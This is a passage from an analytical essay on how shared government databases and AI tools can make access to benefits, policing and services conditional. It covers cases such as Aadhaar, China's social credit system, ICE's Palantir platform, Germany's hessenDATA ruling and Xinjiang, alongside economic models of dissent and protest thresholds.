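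*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues, objects to the researchers' summary of these findings. It calls the reform "pain without gain" and says that the short-lived reconciliation doesn't change this. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation. The randomised part of the study supports Drèze, since the fingerprint check excluded people and produced no measurable savings. Reconciliation did reduce corruption, but the state soon abandoned it, so it is hard to know whether dealers would have adapted or households would have continued to lose out.

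The Wire's *Digital Exclusion* describes Sukra Oram, an 82-year-old who lost benefits because the fingerprint machine no longer recognised hands that had changed with age. Oram died without getting the benefits back. Fingerprint matching is a kind of pattern recognition, so this case involves more AI than the red codes or the draft register. But most of the harm came from an ordinary rule that treated a failed match as a reason to withhold food.

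It can also be hard to find out who has lost benefits. The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable* reports that Jharkhand's government claimed to have removed nearly 300,000 people from its pension lists but refused to publish their names. Researchers could check the removals in one town, but only because local officials gave them a list. Where accidental exclusions are this common, an official could hide a few deliberate ones among them.

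### Social credit in China

The Chinese government does not give every citizen a national score that determines what they may do, though many people in the West believe it does. The social credit system is a large collection of databases, blacklists and rules, and most of it concerns businesses. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, published by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, finds that the system's main purpose has become enforcing existing laws and regulations.

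The best-known list of individuals in China's social credit system names people who have not complied with a court judgment, usually to pay a debt. They face restrictions on travel, jobs and financial services. Beijing Review, a state magazine, reports that this list shrank in 2024 for the first time in a decade. *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* (Interesse) describes March 2025 guidelines that tightened penalties, including bans on government funds and tax incentives, for businesses that the authorities consider seriously dishonest. More than 40 authorities take part in the system's rules for companies, according to the law firm CMS, and an April 2026 plan aims for a unified evaluation of companies' credit.

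Blacklists can do serious harm. A debtor who can't take a fast train or get a loan may find it harder to earn the money to repay. But published rules determine who is blacklisted and what the penalty is, and the system looks more like aggressive debt collection than a judgement of each citizen's loyalty.

Some local schemes came closer to the popular image. The legal scholar Xin Dai found that scoring in Suining and Qingzhen could be used to discourage online complaints, petitions and public protests. Qingzhen's programme judged residents on more than 1,000 criteria. These schemes scored people's politics together with their ordinary conduct, which an economic model suggests can be an effective way to control them.

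### A score that mixes politics with good conduct

*Digital dystopia* (2021), by the economist Jean Tirole, models how a government could use a social score to suppress dissent without much violence. In a draft from January 2020, Tirole called the work "an exercise in (social) science fiction", and he did not claim that any government had already done this.

Each person in the model makes two choices. She decides whether to treat others well, for example by keeping her promises. This takes effort but gives her some satisfaction, and kinder people get more satisfaction from it. She also decides whether to do what the government wants, which is unpleasant if she disagrees with it. Strangers want to know whether she is kind because they may deal with her later, but they don't care about her politics.

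If the government reports the two choices separately, dissent does not hurt anyone's reputation. But it can *bundle* them, giving a good rating only to people who treat others well and also conform. A kind dissenter then gets the same rating as a cheat. She will behave well and conform if

*ve* − *c* + *ν*Δ ≥ *θ*

Here *v* is her kindness, from 0 to 1, *ve* is the satisfaction she gets from treating others well, and *c* is the burden of the effort. Δ is how much kinder strangers consider people with good ratings than people with bad ones, *ν* is how much she cares about this, and *θ* is the burden of conforming.

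For example, suppose *e*, *c* and *ν* are all 10, *θ* is 2, and people's kindness is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Δ is then always one half. If everyone above 0.5 has a good rating, their average kindness is 0.75, and the average of the others is 0.25. Without bundling, a person treats others well if 10*v* − 10 + 5 is at least 0, so the kinder half of the population does so and nobody conforms. With bundling, the same sum must be at least 2, so the cutoff rises to 0.7. Then 30 percent of people treat others well and conform, and 70 percent do neither, including the 20 percent who treated others well before bundling.

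The policy works less well if some people refuse to conform at any price:

| Share who will never conform | Treat others well without bundling | Treat others well and conform with bundling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 12% |

The last column falls partly because fewer people are willing to conform, and partly because those who are willing have less reason to. A bad rating is less embarrassing once many kind people have one on principle. Bundling therefore works best on a population that is already fairly docile.

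Tirole's result also depends on several other assumptions:

- **People deal mostly with strangers.** Neighbours who already know that a woman is kind will ignore her rating.
- **The government has no competitors.** A private company could publish a score that left out politics, and people would use that one instead.
- **The method is public and fixed.** If officials simply give low ratings to people they dislike, the ratings reveal nothing about kindness, and nobody has reason to look at them.
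- **People judge each other by conduct rather than politics.** If many people admired dissenters, a bad rating could even become a badge of honour.

China's social credit system does not meet these conditions nationally, because it has no single score for individuals. Also, a blacklist of people who ignored court judgments can be useful to a lender even if it has no political content.

### Why people would shun dissenters

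The model becomes harsher when a person's score also depends on her friends. Suppose she loses her good rating if she associates with anyone who dissents. People who want good ratings will then avoid dissenters, even if they like them and have no interest in politics, so dissenters lose company as well as reputation. Some people who treat others badly, and so never get a good rating, will still conform only to avoid losing company.

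This can also fail completely. In the example, suppose the company of others is worth 6 to each person and anyone would conform if the alternative were bad enough. If everyone else conforms, a person who dissented would lose the company of the kinder half and the good treatment they would have given her, so she conforms too. But if everyone else dissents, she would have to give up all company to have a good rating, which is worse than sharing a bad rating with everyone, so she dissents too. Both outcomes are stable and the model does not determine which will occur, so a government that punishes friendship might end up with either a silent population or a united opposition.

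A government that runs a mediation layer can make access to services conditional, so it does not have to rely on reputation. In an appendix to the published paper, Tirole adds an economic penalty for people with bad ratings, which is close to conditional access. In the first example, a penalty worth 2 would lower the cutoff from 0.7 back to 0.5, so half the population would conform and treat others well. A penalty worth 7 would lead everyone to do so.

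Penalising dissent alone would be simpler still. Any penalty above 2 would make everyone in that example conform, without a score. Tirole gives two reasons why a government might still prefer to bundle. First, open repression becomes expensive when it affects more than a small minority, and it draws criticism from abroad. Second, people punished only for their politics can say so, which protects their reputation. These reasons hold in the model, but the Russian register suggests that a government may be willing to use plain penalties if it cares enough about the result.

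### What AI changes

Zhengzhou and Russia needed only databases and simple rules to make access to services conditional, so these cases aren't evidence that AI makes conditional access worse. There are still good reasons to expect it to.

AI lets governments set finer conditions on access to services. Restrictions under the Russian register depend on a definite fact, such as an unanswered summons. But a language model can search letters, complaints and records of telephone calls for anyone who fits a vague description, such as "people who seem hostile to the mayor".

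An AI system can also infer a status that nobody has recorded. Zhengzhou's officials had to know who the depositors were, but a system with access to people's messages, payments and movements might guess who was likely to protest. Tirole notes that AI and face recognition have made it much cheaper to map who knows whom.

AI reduces the time officials need to check each person. An official who spent ten minutes on each of a million files would need about a hundred years of full-time work. Software could check the same files in days, so a government could test the whole population in a way it once had to reserve for a few suspects.

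Inference would also make many mistakes. Suppose one person in a thousand organises protests, and the software correctly classifies 95 percent of organisers and 95 percent of everyone else. Among a million people, it would flag 950 organisers and almost 50,000 others. Fewer than 2 percent of the people flagged would be organisers, so the list would be almost useless for finding them, though a ruler who mainly wanted to intimidate people might not mind. A government could also use the same technology to protect people. For example, if an old woman's fingerprint scan failed three times, it could send someone to her home with her grain.

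### When courts and publicity undo it

One objection is that people find out about such abuses and stop them. In Zhengzhou, the authorities punished five people within about a week of the first press reports. In February 2020, a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined many agencies' records to find possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Australia's Robodebt scheme ended after people challenged it in court.

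This objection is right about much conditional access, and is one reason not to treat every shared database as a step towards tyranny. But success has often been partial. In 2018, India's Supreme Court limited the use of Aadhaar, for instance by stopping private companies from demanding it, but still let the government require it for welfare benefits. In Zhengzhou, the Communist Party's discipline body imposed the penalties rather than an independent court, and depositors' codes turned red again despite them.

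The Zhengzhou depositors, like others who succeeded, could see what had happened to them and knew other people in the same position. They also had an innocent explanation for their journey. A person whose claim takes ten days longer than it should, or whose AI assistant never mentions a benefit, has none of these advantages. She has no decision to appeal, and a journalist would have no story until someone compared hundreds of cases.

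## Police and security work through shared AI systems

Benefits agencies mostly deal with people who have asked them for something, but police can look up anyone, including people who will never find out. Many forces now do this through a *shared analysis platform*, software that searches many databases at once and shows an officer the results in one place. One of the best-documented examples is ELITE, an app that the data company Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

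### From a record to an arrest

ELITE receives records from several parts of government. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which drew on internal ICE material, reports that the Department of Health and Human Services supplies addresses. Other addresses are in warrants and criminal records. According to the *AI Use Case Inventory* of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, a commercial language model extracts these addresses, and ELITE uses language models only for this.

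Such software then has to work out which records belong to the same person. This is easy when the records share a file number. Otherwise, the software usually has to compare names, birth dates and old addresses. Two people may share these details, and clerks may enter them incorrectly, so a wrong match can attach one person's criminal record to someone else.

Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* describes a map that shows ICE officers possible targets. Selecting a person opens a dossier with a photograph, a date of birth and a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the person is to be at a given address. An officer can also draw a boundary around a neighbourhood to see many possible targets inside it.

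The score leaves out some errors that an officer might assume it covers. Suppose a score of 80 means an 80 percent chance that the item it rates is correct. Suppose also that there is a 95 percent chance that the software has joined the right records and a 95 percent chance that the person's immigration status is up to date. If these errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 72 percent, but the officer still sees a score of 80.

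Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes testimony in a lawsuit that the app's map showed people with an "immigration nexus", a term that could cover any past contact with the immigration authorities and include naturalised citizens. An officer testified that the leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". In the town of Woodburn, officers ran a van's number plate, found that its owner was on a target list and followed it without confirming who was driving. They later photographed a woman and ran her face through a second app, Mobile Fortify, which found only a "similar person" and, on a second search, returned somebody else.

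DHS decided that ELITE is not "high-impact" AI, a category that requires extra testing and monitoring. It reasons that the AI only tidies up addresses and that officers check each lead before they act. That may fairly describe the language model, but the whole platform influences where officers go, and the Oregon testimony suggests they sometimes checked very little.

An officer who doubts a lead may also struggle to trace it. An address might have passed from a clinic through two health agencies before it reached ICE, and a link between two people may exist only because software inferred it. An older ICE analysis system tagged its results with their source records, so deleting a record would normally delete the results too. Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* found no equivalent public rule for the platform ICE is now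 building.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that software can protect privacy better than paper can. In a shareholder letter quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*, he cites permissions that limit what each official can see and audit logs that record misuse. He is right that audit logs can reveal when an officer looks up his former wife, which paper files can't do. Logs help much less when the search was authorised but the record was wrong.

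Permissions also depend on who grants them. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that ELITE comes as standard on every deportation officer's phone. One said that recruits could use it before their background checks were complete. Loftus also reports that DHS never published the app's legally required privacy assessment, and that neither DHS nor Palantir responded to his questions.

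### What ICE buys and which records it gets

ICE has used Palantir's software for more than a decade, under presidents of both parties, as Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) points out. The agency has since bought much more, including commercial data from Thomson Reuters. FedScoop's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* reports that the data contract will let ICE monitor a million people and try to identify crime before it happens. An earlier contractor had provided a similar service since 2020.

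| Contract | What ICE gets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir case management, since 2022 | Investigators' case files, with upgrades and maintenance | Up to almost $160 million |
| ImmigrationOS, added to that contract in April 2025 | Help with choosing whom to arrest, tracking people who leave and organising deportations | About $30 million at first |
| Palantir case management and analysis, June 2026 | Case files and analytical tools in one system | About $45.8 million |
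| Thomson Reuters, September 2026 | Commercial data and analysts | Up to $125 million over five years |

These purchases show the switching costs described earlier. One reason ICE gave for choosing Palantir in 2025 was that the company's software already processed the necessary data, according to a contract document reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. In 2026, ICE cancelled a planned competition for a system that vets visa applicants and decided to move the work to Palantir. Biometric Update, in *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry*, found no explanation of how ICE had selected the company.

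ICE gets its software through contracts, but it also needs other agencies' records. It made an agreement with the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and more than 20 states sued. In December 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the health agency could share some details, such as addresses, about immigrants in those states who lacked lawful status.

According to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, in January the health agency sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and ICE passed it to Palantir. After Chhabria paused the sharing in May, the health agency sent the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, searched more widely a day later and found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE official told the court it was technically difficult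 to promise that no other copies existed. Palantir says it has purged the file.

The government says nobody used the second copy for law enforcement, and nothing suggests the repeated transfer was deliberate. But a court can limit what an agency does with records only if the agency knows where they are. In September, Chhabria ordered both sides to agree on what his injunction should cover (Lotshaw, 2026, *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*).

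The Justice Department also collected voter records from states and gave them to Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. In October 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, declared this illegal and called it an "attempt to decide who gets to vote", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026). The government says it is enforcing the law that only citizens may vote. Later that month, a judge in California stopped ICE agents from visiting certain homes in nine states to ask about voting. *Judge Halts DHS Voter Probes Over Flawed Citizenship Data* (Briseño, 2026) reports that the judge found that the data was flawed and that citizens had been targeted.

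Of these American cases, one in Maine comes closest to using a shared platform against critics. In January 2026, an ICE investigator created records on eight people observing immigration arrests. The government says he considered them potential threats to officers. It has acknowledged that his entry about one of them, Carlyn Williams, led border officers to stop her in March as she returned from Canada. Biometric Update reports that ICE's case system has long sent such records to the border agency. As with Russia's draft register, the officers who stopped her did not have to agree with the entry.

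Courts have restrained some of this. In February, the Oregon judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, barred agents there from making arrests without a warrant unless the person is likely to escape (Rush, 2026, *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon*). The government appealed in April. His order limits the arrests but leaves the app in place, and the platform has continued to grow. Biometric Update's *ICE commits more than $21M to Thomson Reuters intelligence and surveillance services* cites a November report in The Atlantic that ICE is testing a phone app that scans number plates and synchronises with ELITE.

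There is a reasonable case for software like this. Congress has told ICE to remove people who have no right to stay, and the agency has less need to search a whole neighbourhood if it knows where someone lives. Better address data could send fewer armed officers to the wrong door. In Oregon, though, Kasubhai found that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where many farm workers lived. It is unclear from his account how many of those arrests would have happened without the app.

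### Where Germany's constitutional court drew a line

Police in the German state of Hesse have used hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir's software, since 2017. It searches the force's case files, reports of everyday incidents and data from seized phones, among other sources. Incident reports name victims and witnesses as well as suspects.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) summarises a judgment of 16 February 2023 that found both states' laws on such analysis unconstitutional. Hesse's police were using their powers thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's had not yet used theirs. The court ruled against the laws even though it accepted that automated analysis can find signs of serious crime that officers would otherwise miss, and that no gentler method works equally well.

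Its reasoning turned on what happens when police combine records. They may have collected each one lawfully, but software can use them to infer new facts about a person and come close to a full profile. The court treated this as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification. How much justification depends on what the law lets the software do:

| What the law allows | When police may use it |
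|---|---|
| Broad data and powerful methods, which can produce detailed profiles | To protect life, liberty or similarly weighty interests, and only from an identifiable danger |
| Less intrusive analysis | To prevent fairly serious crime if there is an identifiable danger, or to protect the weightiest interests on somewhat less evidence |
| Only what officers could realistically have found by hand, more slowly | For purposes compatible with those for which the data was collected |

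An *identifiable danger* means, roughly, that facts already point to a particular threat and to the people who might be behind it. Police can't meet that test by searching everyone's records for unusual patterns. Both laws set a much lower threshold. They also put almost no limit on the data or methods police could use, so they would have allowed self-learning systems and predictions of who was dangerous.

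Hesse's police said they used the software more cautiously than this, and much of it did not yet exist. The court replied that it had to judge what the law permitted. This reasoning is probably the most useful part of the judgment for other countries, because an agency can add a function to an existing platform much faster than a parliament can debate it.

The court struck down Hamburg's provision with immediate effect but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Until then, officers in Hesse could use it only if they suspected that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger life or the state. They also had to record their reasons each time and exclude data from phone taps, informants and other intrusive methods.

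Hesse amended its law that July and kept the platform. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister promised to write the court's requirements into the state's police law, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). The state did so in 2024, and its police began using VeRA, a Palantir system. They had bought it in 2022 under a framework contract that other German forces can also use. Baden-Württemberg signed up in March 2025, eight months before its parliament passed a law allowing police to use the software.

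A rights group that had helped bring the original case filed a complaint against Bavaria's law in July 2025. More German police could use such platforms after the judgment than before it. The court had said that parliaments could authorise the software if they set proper limits, so this is not necessarily a failure. Germans argued about those limits mainly by challenging the laws themselves, while Americans have had to challenge particular transfers and arrests after they happened.

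### Whether surveillance reduces dissent

These American and German cases don't show whether shared police systems make a government harder to oppose. The best statistical evidence comes from China.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. It found that local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. The companies that won these contracts produced 49 percent more software products over the following two years, which suggests that repression also helped the industry grow.

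It is harder to tell whether the cameras worked. Governments buy them where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make cameras appear to cause protests. The researchers instead used the weather, which affects how much people protest for reasons unrelated to the police. As an invented example, suppose good weather raises the usual number of protests from 4 to 6 in a city with few cameras, but only from 4 to 5 in a city with many. The cameras may be holding back the extra protest. In the real data, good weather also led to less additional unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

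The researchers acknowledge that they could not estimate the effect on unrest directly. Cities that buy many cameras may also hire more police or warn more activists, and the weather can't fully separate the effects of these measures from the effect of the cameras. The unrest data also comes from news reports, so a city that became better at intimidating journalists would seem calmer. The finding is good evidence that facial recognition is associated with less protest, and moderate evidence that it reduces it.

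*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) offers a reason why a ruler would want such systems. A ruler who doesn't know who the determined opponents are can keep the peace by spending money on everyone, but one who knows can arrest them and spend less. Imagine a town of 10,000 people with 200 potential leaders of a revolt. Services that keep the town content cost 50 per person, or 500,000 in total. If finding and jailing each leader costs 1,000, the government can jail all 200 for 200,000 and cut the services, including for the 9,800 people who never opposed anyone.

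In this example, services would be cheaper than repression if the government had to jail more than 500 people to be sure of catching the 200. More accurate surveillance reduces the number it has to jail, so it can make repression attractive to a government that previously found it too expensive.

Xu tested the theory on Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times, comparing changes in each county with changes in others over the same period (*difference-in-differences*). After introducing surveillance, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. The method assumes that the counties would have followed similar paths without surveillance, which would not hold if a county installed it because it was already planning a crackdown. Most of the technology was also simpler than current AI, so the results are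 better evidence of what improved information can do for a ruler than of how much AI adds.

Both studies concern a one-party state where the police answer to the ruling party. The same cameras might have a much smaller effect under an elected government, which would face courts and voters if it cut services and arrested activists.

### Xinjiang

The most complete documented case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a region of western China where about half the people are Uyghurs or belong to other mostly Muslim groups. Human Rights Watch obtained the app that officials used to work with the platform, had a security company reverse engineer it, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

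The platform collected data from checkpoints, cameras and officials' visits to people's homes. Officials entered details as personal as blood type and received instructions through the app on whom to investigate. Reasons for suspicion included using WhatsApp, using too much electricity and avoiding the front door. Many of the rules were simple. For instance, the platform could flag a driver whose car was registered to someone else.

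According to leaked government bulletins, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as the *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to what the government called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Former detainees describe the training centres as prison camps. Officials reviewed the flags, since they did not detain everyone, but the review plainly offered little protection.

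Human Rights Watch also found that the app let superiors assign tasks to local officials and score their performance. An official who preferred to leave a neighbour alone could no longer do so quietly, because someone else could see the unfinished task. The app therefore reduced officials' discretion as well as monitoring citizens.

The platform did not reduce the number of officials the government needed. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in the year to August 2017. People still staffed the checkpoints, visited the homes and ran the camps. East Germany's Stasi also depended on a huge workforce. More capable AI might replace some of Xinjiang's recruits, but the evidence from Xinjiang only shows what a state can do with software and mass recruitment together.

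The Chinese government says it was fighting terrorism, and that the centres taught job skills and had released everyone by the end of 2019. Attackers killed dozens of people at a market in the regional capital in 2014, so the threat was real. But most of the behaviour the platform flagged was legal and harmless. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

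### If police could catch everyone

Most people would welcome a system that solved every murder. The same system might also detect every minor breach of the law, which some writers think would do lasting damage.

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, argued in *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013) that societies change their laws partly because some people break them for years without being caught. American states once banned gay sex and cannabis. If police had caught everyone who broke these laws, few people could have learned from experience that the laws were mistaken, and there would have been little support for changing them.

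The argument needs some adjustment, because courts often can't test a law unless somebody enforces it. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879 but hardly ever prosecuted anyone, and in 1961 the Supreme Court refused to consider a challenge for that reason. Campaigners needed an arrest as well as decades of quiet disobedience, so they opened a clinic to get themselves arrested, and the court struck down the law in 1965.

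President Ulysses Grant argued the opposite in 1869, saying that the best way to get a bad law repealed was to enforce it strictly. This seems true of laws that burden most voters. If cameras fined every driver who went slightly too fast, the speed limits would probably change within a year. Strict enforcement works much less well against a law that burdens an unpopular minority, or people who can't vote, such as the immigrants ICE looks for.

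Better detection has substantial benefits, even when the system is fairly narrow. Denmark greatly expanded its police DNA database in 2005, and Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø (2021) found that adding offenders to it reduced reoffending within a year by up to 42 percent. Offenders who expected to be caught committed fewer crimes, and more of them found jobs or returned to education.

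Software could also make enforcement fairer. Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello (2021) studied speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol, whose officers often recorded a speed below the true one to spare a driver a larger fine. Officers did this less often for minority drivers, and the researchers estimated that about two in five officers discriminated. A camera that fined everyone by the same rule would remove the officer's choice of whom to spare.

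The Danish evidence supports a database that helps solve serious crimes, but not a single platform that joins health, voting and travel records to enforce every law. A DNA database also leaves people free to break a bad law about whom they may love or what they may smoke, so a country could have much of the benefit that Anker and colleagues measured and still keep that freedom, as Marlinspike wants.

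Police are likely to detect far more offences than they can pursue. Suppose a platform finds that 300,000 of a city's million residents have each committed a minor offence, and the police have time for 3,000 cases. If they choose cases at random, each offender has a 1 percent chance of being pursued, whatever her politics. If they choose from a list of the mayor's critics, every case is still legally sound, and a critic who objects will have to explain why she should not be fined for an offence she committed.

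## Why citizens find it harder to leave or to resist

A critic who expects the mayor's police to single her out could try to leave, either by avoiding the layer or by moving abroad. She could also join others to demand a different mayor. Hirschman called these options exit and voice, and a mediation layer can make both harder.

### What a person gives up by avoiding the layer

The cost of avoiding the layer depends on what passes through it.

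| If the layer handles | A person who avoids it may lose |
|---|---|
| Benefits | Her income, or weeks of waiting for an appointment at a counter |
| Licences | The right to drive, run a shop or practise a profession |
| Banking | An account that can receive wages and pay rent |
| Travel | A passport, and in some countries a train ticket |
| Legal status | Proof that she may live and work where she does |

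Opting out of a government identity check is harder when private companies rely on it too. Britain has replaced most immigrants' residence cards with *eVisas*, online records of a person's right to stay. Before hiring someone, employers must check this right, and private landlords in England must do the same before letting a home. A foreign resident who won't use the online account may therefore struggle to find a job or a flat.

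Companies often have good reasons to use a government's identity check. Banks must identify their customers by law, and a shared system may be cheaper and more accurate than having a clerk photocopy documents. In 2018, India's Supreme Court stopped companies from demanding Aadhaar. Parliament then changed the law so that banks and telephone companies could accept it from customers who volunteered it, though some may do so only because the alternative takes days.

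Suppose a woman would pay up to 500 dollars a year to stay outside the mediation layer. She deals with five agencies on paper, and each costs her an extra 60 dollars a year in time and travel, or 300 dollars in total. Then one agency closes its counter, so she loses an allowance worth 400 dollars a year, and her bank starts charging her 150 dollars a year to identify her by hand. With the 240 dollars for the other four agencies, staying out now costs her 790 dollars a year, so she signs up, although she likes the layer no better than before.

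Her decision also affects the people who still use the counter. If a counter costs $1 million a year to run, each visit costs $10 when people make 100,000 visits a year and $100 when they make 10,000. As more people sign up for the layer, the agency has a stronger financial case for closing the counter, and the people still using the counter are often those who find the layer hardest to use.

Some people leave anyway. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed to count the use of more public benefits against immigrants who applied for permanent residence. About one in seven adults in immigrant families told the Urban Institute, a research organisation, that they or a relative had avoided benefits that year for fear of harming such an application. They gave up help with food, medical care or housing that they may have badly needed.

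### Emigration and informal life

Emigration is a more complete exit, but it requires money, a country that will admit the person and usually a skill that employers there want. Someone who is ill or cares for a parent can rarely leave. Supplemental Security Income, an American payment to older and disabled people with little money, normally stops after 30 days abroad.

Emigrants still need documents from the state they left. In September 2023 Belarus stopped its embassies from renewing passports, so exiles have to return to get a new one. Many had fled after the 2020 protests and could expect arrest on return.

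Emigration can even help a ruler, because critics who leave can no longer organise at home. Hirschman applied his theory to East Germany in a 1993 article, arguing that departures weakened the opposition there for decades. Almost 3 million people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and it later expelled some of its best-known critics to the West. In 1989 the effect reversed, because so many people fled through Hungary that those who stayed began to protest.

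Other people stay but live informally, working for cash and avoiding registration. The International Labour Organization estimates that around 2 billion people, more than half of the world's workers, have informal jobs. Most do so because they can't find anything better, and they usually go without pensions or sick pay. People give up the least by living this way where the state provides little. Where benefits are generous and cash is rarely used, it may suit a healthy plumber with loyal customers, but few others. Good public services therefore make it harder to leave the formal system, even if the government doesn't intend to trap anyone.

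### How a protest grows

People who can't leave may still protest together. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why a crowd's behaviour can be hard to predict from its members' opinions. Each person in his model has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be acting before she joins in.

Suppose 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they join, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, the person with threshold 1 then joins, and so on until all 100 take part. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The person with threshold 0 still acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so the protest ends with one participant. An observer would probably conclude that the first crowd was furious and the second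 content, although they differ only in one person's threshold.

A government that could guess people's thresholds could stop the protest by dealing with one person:

| What the government does | How many people act |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Detains the person with threshold 0 beforehand | 0 |
| Threatens the pension of the person with threshold 10, who then waits for 11 others | 10 |
| Grants the person with threshold 50 a permit, so she stays at home | 50 |

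A mediation layer's records might show a government who is likely to act first, and the layer could deliver a threat or a favour to those people privately. The authorities in Zhengzhou made something like a selective concession when they repaid bank customers with smaller deposits first, which gave many of them less reason to demonstrate again.

Real crowds are less fragile than Granovetter's example because many people share each threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 people, ten at every threshold from 0 to 99. If the government stops nine of the ten people who would act first, the tenth still sets off everybody else, so it has to find all ten. If it has a 90 percent chance of finding each, independently, it finds all ten only 35 percent of the time. If the chance of finding each is 99 percent, it finds all ten 90 percent of the time. Modest improvements in surveillance could therefore matter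 a great deal, but only once surveillance is already very good.

The model also assumes that larger crowds attract people, which isn't always true. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) told some students in Hong Kong how many of their classmates planned to attend a 2016 protest march. Students who learned that more were going than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed. Granovetter's assumption probably fits a dangerous protest, where numbers offer safety, better than a legal annual march.

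Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist who maintains a large dataset of mass movements, describes in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025) how governments already use selective methods. Governments try to avoid public brutality because it can bring more people onto the streets. Instead, they jail a few people they can portray as terrorists or traitors. They also control what people know about each other. Myanmar's military rulers cut internet access so that opponents could not organise on Facebook, restored it so that news of a horrific execution could spread, and then cut it again.

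Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, argues that governments have become better at identifying dissidents before a mass protest forms. A ruler who prevents the protest also avoids depending on soldiers' willingness to fire on the crowd.

### Why rulers can still be surprised

Thresholds and opinions are both hard to observe. The economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for hiding one's real views out of fear of the consequences. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he argued that this explains why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many East Europeans privately opposed their governments but supported them in public, and each could see only other people's public support. When a few protested, others discovered how many people agreed with them, and speaking out became safer.

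Kuran cited a survey that asked East Germans, a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and more than three-quarters said it had surprised them completely. The Stasi, the East German secret police, had files on millions of these people and did not foresee the revolution either.

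AI could reduce this uncertainty by reading private messages and comparing them with people's movements, which might reveal discontent that nobody had expressed in public. But people who know about the system will hide their views from it too. They may praise the government in messages to their families and ask the state's assistant only harmless questions. The ruler then has more data, but a larger share of it is false. Surveillance probably works best while people don't realise how much it covers, and may become less informative as they learn to fear it.

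Even accurate knowledge of people's opinions would not be enough to predict whether they will act. In Granovetter's model, two crowds can have the same opinions and differ only in how many others must act before one person joins them. She may not know that number herself until she has to decide.

### Whether the state needs its citizens

A protest has more force if the government needs the people who take part. Kulveit and colleagues, who expect AI to weaken this need, think it may have done even more than elections to make states serve their people. Drawing on the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, they point to three things states have needed:

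- **Labour.** States that wanted productive economies had to educate their workers. In South Korea and Taiwan, this investment helped lead to democracy about two generations later.
- **Taxes.** Governments collect most taxes because people comply, and it would be very expensive to force everyone.
- **Military service.** A state that relied on a motivated army of ordinary people had reason to give them political rights.

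If AI did most of the work, the government could tax the profits from AI instead of people's wages, so it would lose less revenue by neglecting schools or hospitals. It might also need fewer human soldiers and police. Politicians would risk less by ignoring voters or taking away their rights, and citizens would have less work and tax money to withhold in response.

This is still a long way off. Taxes on personal income and payrolls supply about four-fifths of American federal revenue. Strikes can also still force governments to act. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, describes how hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike in February 2020 to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, where Covid was spreading. The government closed all but three of the crossings.

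A mediation layer on its own would weaken a strike by benefits clerks, because payments would continue without them. It would do little to weaken a strike by nurses, lorry drivers or electricians, because only robots could replace many of them.

### The comparison with oil-funded states

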